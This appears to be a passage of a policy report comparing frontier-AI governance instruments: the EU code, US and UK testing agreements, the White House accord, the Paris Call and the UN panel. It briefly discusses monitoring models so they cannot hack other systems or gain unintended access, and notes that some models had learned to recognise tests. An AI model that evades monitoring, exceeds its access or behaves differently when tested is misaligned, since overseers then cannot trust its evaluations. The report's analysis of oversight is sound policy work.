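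Campaigners also pointed to a change that suited the providers. The second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third made this optional. This is better evidence of influence than a list of workshops, although it does not show that the workshops caused the change. The chairs may have decided that discrimination fitted poorly with the other risks on the list, such as help with building biological weapons. The final text is still demanding. Developers must give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They must also have qualified outsiders evaluate each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators. They must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

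About two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese company.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the law requires companies to meet the duties behind it. Those duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, though the code does not create the legal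 presumption of compliance that a European standard does. Meta, which has not signed, has to meet the same duties another way.

The Council of Europe's letters lack this legal backing. A developer has a reason to accept a two-day reporting deadline from the Commission, because otherwise it must persuade the same regulator that its own method is as good. If the Council of Europe asked for the same deadline, a developer could decline and lose little more than the use of a logo.

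### Testing agreements with government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have gained the closest access to frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the center since 2024, renegotiated their agreements.

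Under these agreements, government staff can evaluate a model before its release, assess it again afterwards and carry out joint research. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators can see what a model can do, including what its safeguards would normally block. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

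Microsoft also reached an agreement with the British institute that month. They plan to study how to evaluate dangerous capabilities, how well safeguards work, and how conversational systems affect users in sensitive situations, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft and the U.S. center plan to develop shared datasets and methods for testing how systems fail or how people might misuse them.

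All of this is far more useful to someone writing a standard than a promise to exchange views. But the testers are less independent than the word "government" suggests. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and its previous director lost the post after four days because White House officials were worried about ties to Anthropic, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports. The director had given up shares in the company to take the job. Such a center is hard to staff because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the firms that build them. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

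The British institute runs a research fund partly financed by companies it tests. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the fund, called the Alignment Project, which is about a fifth of its total of more than £27 million. Microsoft also contributed, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money pays for outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, and there is no sign that it has affected a test result.

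Britain has also found that its access to new models depends on the US government. In September 2026, news outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported, citing The Telegraph, that the White House had since reversed its decision.

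The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, soon confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes Narayan as saying that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

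The Council of Europe would be in a weaker position than Britain, which is a close American ally and has its own expert testers. Even if Anthropic promised in a letter to give the organisation evidence about every new model, a request from the White House could stop it from doing so, and better wording in the letter could not fully solve this problem.

The companies had their own reasons to cooperate with the US government. Tom's Hardware notes that the May agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release. The president instead ordered a voluntary system in June. The government finalised the system's framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that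 the government had gone through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Smaller developers were unhappy, and critics feared that the government was giving some companies a head start. In a letter of 9 September, advocates asked the president to release the framework and develop it openly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The Council of Europe handled its AI convention more openly than this, since observers could at least comment on the drafts. Intergovernmental bodies are slow partly because they consult so many people, but wide consultation also makes it harder for a few large companies to be the only outsiders who know the rules.

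### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page text. The companies promised four layers of control. They would monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of oversight. The monitoring should also prevent models from hacking into other systems or gaining access in unintended ways.

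The accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House announced some after a meeting on 3 December, and TNW's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The promise about the board committee is less firm, as companies "will aim" to have it meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

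A vague voluntary text can become more specific within about two months when a government keeps asking. Outsiders will be able to tell in January whether each company has hired an auditor. Judging the quality of the audit will be much harder because, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither creates a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a lenient firm.

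The companies also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", which gives them more control over the rules than any partner has had in Strasbourg. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this arrangement may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued developers over alleged coordination to slow AI development. An intergovernmental body could offer a more neutral place for such meetings, with governments present and public minutes, but it could not promise that a competition authority would approve of what the companies agreed.

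### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is closer in form to an international partnership, since governments and companies signed the same text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four research and civil society groups. One of these groups is SaferAI, whose researchers gave the developers' Seoul frameworks low scores.

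A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI, for a total of nine countries and nine companies. The wording also differs slightly. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian text does not.

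The declaration has no deadlines, and developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". This support should also be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that already works with CAISI may not have to do anything new.

Other parts are stronger. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Most rules on AI products don't apply until a company puts a model on the market, so this commitment covers a period they miss. All signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. CDNET could then compare evidence across developers without handling any models or secrets itself.

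TNW's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that a safety group thinks it lacks enforcement power. The United States took part in the talks through its treasury secretary but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Google and Meta did sign the White House accord, so they do not object to voluntary commitments as such.

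| Instrument | Made with | What developers accepted | Deadlines | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, 2025 | European Commission | Safety frameworks, reports on models, outside evaluation with exceptions, incident reports | Yes, including two to fifteen days for incidents | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties |
| Testing agreements, renewed or extended in 2026 | UK and US government institutes | Access to models before and after release | None announced | Voluntary |
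| White House accord, September 2026 | US government | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | A group of governments | Shutdown mechanisms, outside evaluation "where appropriate", shared findings | None | Voluntary |

### The United Nations

Of these arrangements, only the United Nations includes both the United States and China. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals and assess the evidence without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

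Industry tried to influence the design of both. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), also a partner of the Council of Europe, commented on an early draft of the resolution. It asked for "equal opportunity to participate" for member states and others, called it essential that the panel include industry representatives, and wanted protection against "undue political interference" in the results. At that stage the panel was to have an expert committee of 20 people and an advisory committee of 40, and CCIA proposed describing both committees as "multistakeholder".

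The Assembly chose a single panel without seats for industry. Company employees can be members, but not as company representatives, and all members must disclose their conflicts of interest. This is a sensible but incomplete way to separate knowledge from interests, because an employee's income still depends on the company. Since the panel only describes the evidence, a biased member can influence the wording of a rule only indirectly. At the Council of Europe, by contrast, the partner companies took part directly in the committee that was negotiating the treaty.

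The panel has no power to demand evidence from developers. It also lacks support from the United States, the government with the most influence over them, which voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2.

On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A treaty within that time looks unlikely, given how long the AI convention took, and a political declaration is more realistic. Governments could also build on existing texts such as the Paris Call, but they would have to persuade the two countries whose companies lead the field, neither of which has signed it.

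### The arguments over bringing developers in

Supporters of partnership can point out that developers know some things about frontier AI that nobody else does. A developer knows how often its safeguards fail in ordinary use, what its staff saw during training and which tests it stopped trusting because models had learned to recognise them. Outsiders may not know which questions to ask. Critics can reply that a committee needs this knowledge but doesn't have to give the company a seat, and they are right about the seat. Government institutes get much of this knowledge through testing, but the Council of Europe has no such institute, so it would still depend on developers' goodwill.

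Partnership may also get developers used to disclosure before any law requires it. After developers promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, the EU code required its signatories to have one, and California required by law that developers publish one. By then, many companies already had a framework and staff who knew how to write one. That may have made the laws easier to pass and to obey, although legislators might have acted anyway.

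The best reply is that voluntary promises can also postpone laws. According to Crowell & Moring, the White House accord suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into legislation. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles, but a company that opposes the bill can now argue that it already does most of what the bill would require. Whether an agreement leads to a law or replaces one probably depends on whether it has an end date and whether anyone checks the results. Companies' past performance is not reassuring, since they averaged only 53% when Wang and colleagues scored them on the 2023 White House commitments.

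The main objection to partnership is that developers would help to define their own duties. A developer that had built its tests around one definition of a dangerous capability would naturally recommend that definition, and a committee with little expertise might adopt it without noticing what it left out. Smaller developers could then face rules that fit a larger rival's product. Supporters can answer that although companies took part in drafting the EU code, independent experts wrote it, and it contains duties that Meta refused to accept. This is a good answer where a body has the money for independent drafters and a law that sets the aims, but CDNET currently has neither.

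Critics also worry that the public may mistake a partnership for oversight, especially if the publicity overstates what the company has agreed to, as UNESCO's did in 2024. This mistake would be more dangerous with a frontier developer, because a government might delay its own checks, believing that an international organisation was already overseeing the company. Supporters can reply that publicity gives critics a promise to quote, but the Council of Europe's letters contain almost nothing that a developer could be shown to have broken.

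These arguments support an agreement to supply evidence much more strongly than one that leads to a seat on a drafting committee. The present letters, however, have helped companies get onto committees without obliging them to supply any evidence.

### Clauses for an adapted agreement

An adapted letter could be far more precise while remaining non-binding. The table lists the clauses it would need and shows whether frontier developers have accepted similar ones in the four instruments above.

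| Clause | Accepted elsewhere? |
|---|---|
| Evidence on named subjects, including from unreleased models | Yes, in the testing agreements |
| Secure handling of sensitive evidence | Yes, the US agreements allow for classified testing |
| Evaluation by outsiders | Yes, in the EU code and the accord, but companies hire the evaluators; government institutes also test models |
| Incident reports by a fixed deadline | Yes, in the EU code |
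| Publication of non-sensitive findings in a standard format | In principle, in the Paris Call, but without a date |
| Notice to the organisation when a government blocks access | No |
| Evidence in writing or at hearings, without a seat in the drafting | Partly, since independent experts wrote the EU code |
| No funding or hospitality for the body's work on standards | No, and OpenAI and Microsoft fund research through the British institute |
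| Use of the logo only after the company has delivered, and an end date | No |

Under the notice clause, a committee would at least know that its evidence was incomplete and why, though it would not regain access. To keep sensitive material secure, the Council of Europe could ask a government institute to examine it and send the committee a summary. The Council would then depend on that institute's independence, so it should use more than one institute where it can.

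Developers have mostly accepted clauses about testing and reporting, and hardly any that limit their own influence. There is little sign that governments asked for such limits, so developers may not have refused them. The strictest clauses they accepted came from the EU, which can fine them, so an organisation without that power should expect harder negotiations. The Council of Europe's strongest bargaining tools are its logo and its committee seats, and it currently offers the logo to every partner in advance.

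Microsoft would be the obvious company to start with. It has signed the EU code, both kinds of testing agreement, the Paris Call and the new framework agreement with the Council of Europe. Adding its existing promises on testing and incidents to that framework agreement would place little extra burden on the company, and the two sides could publish the text so that other developers knew what to expect.
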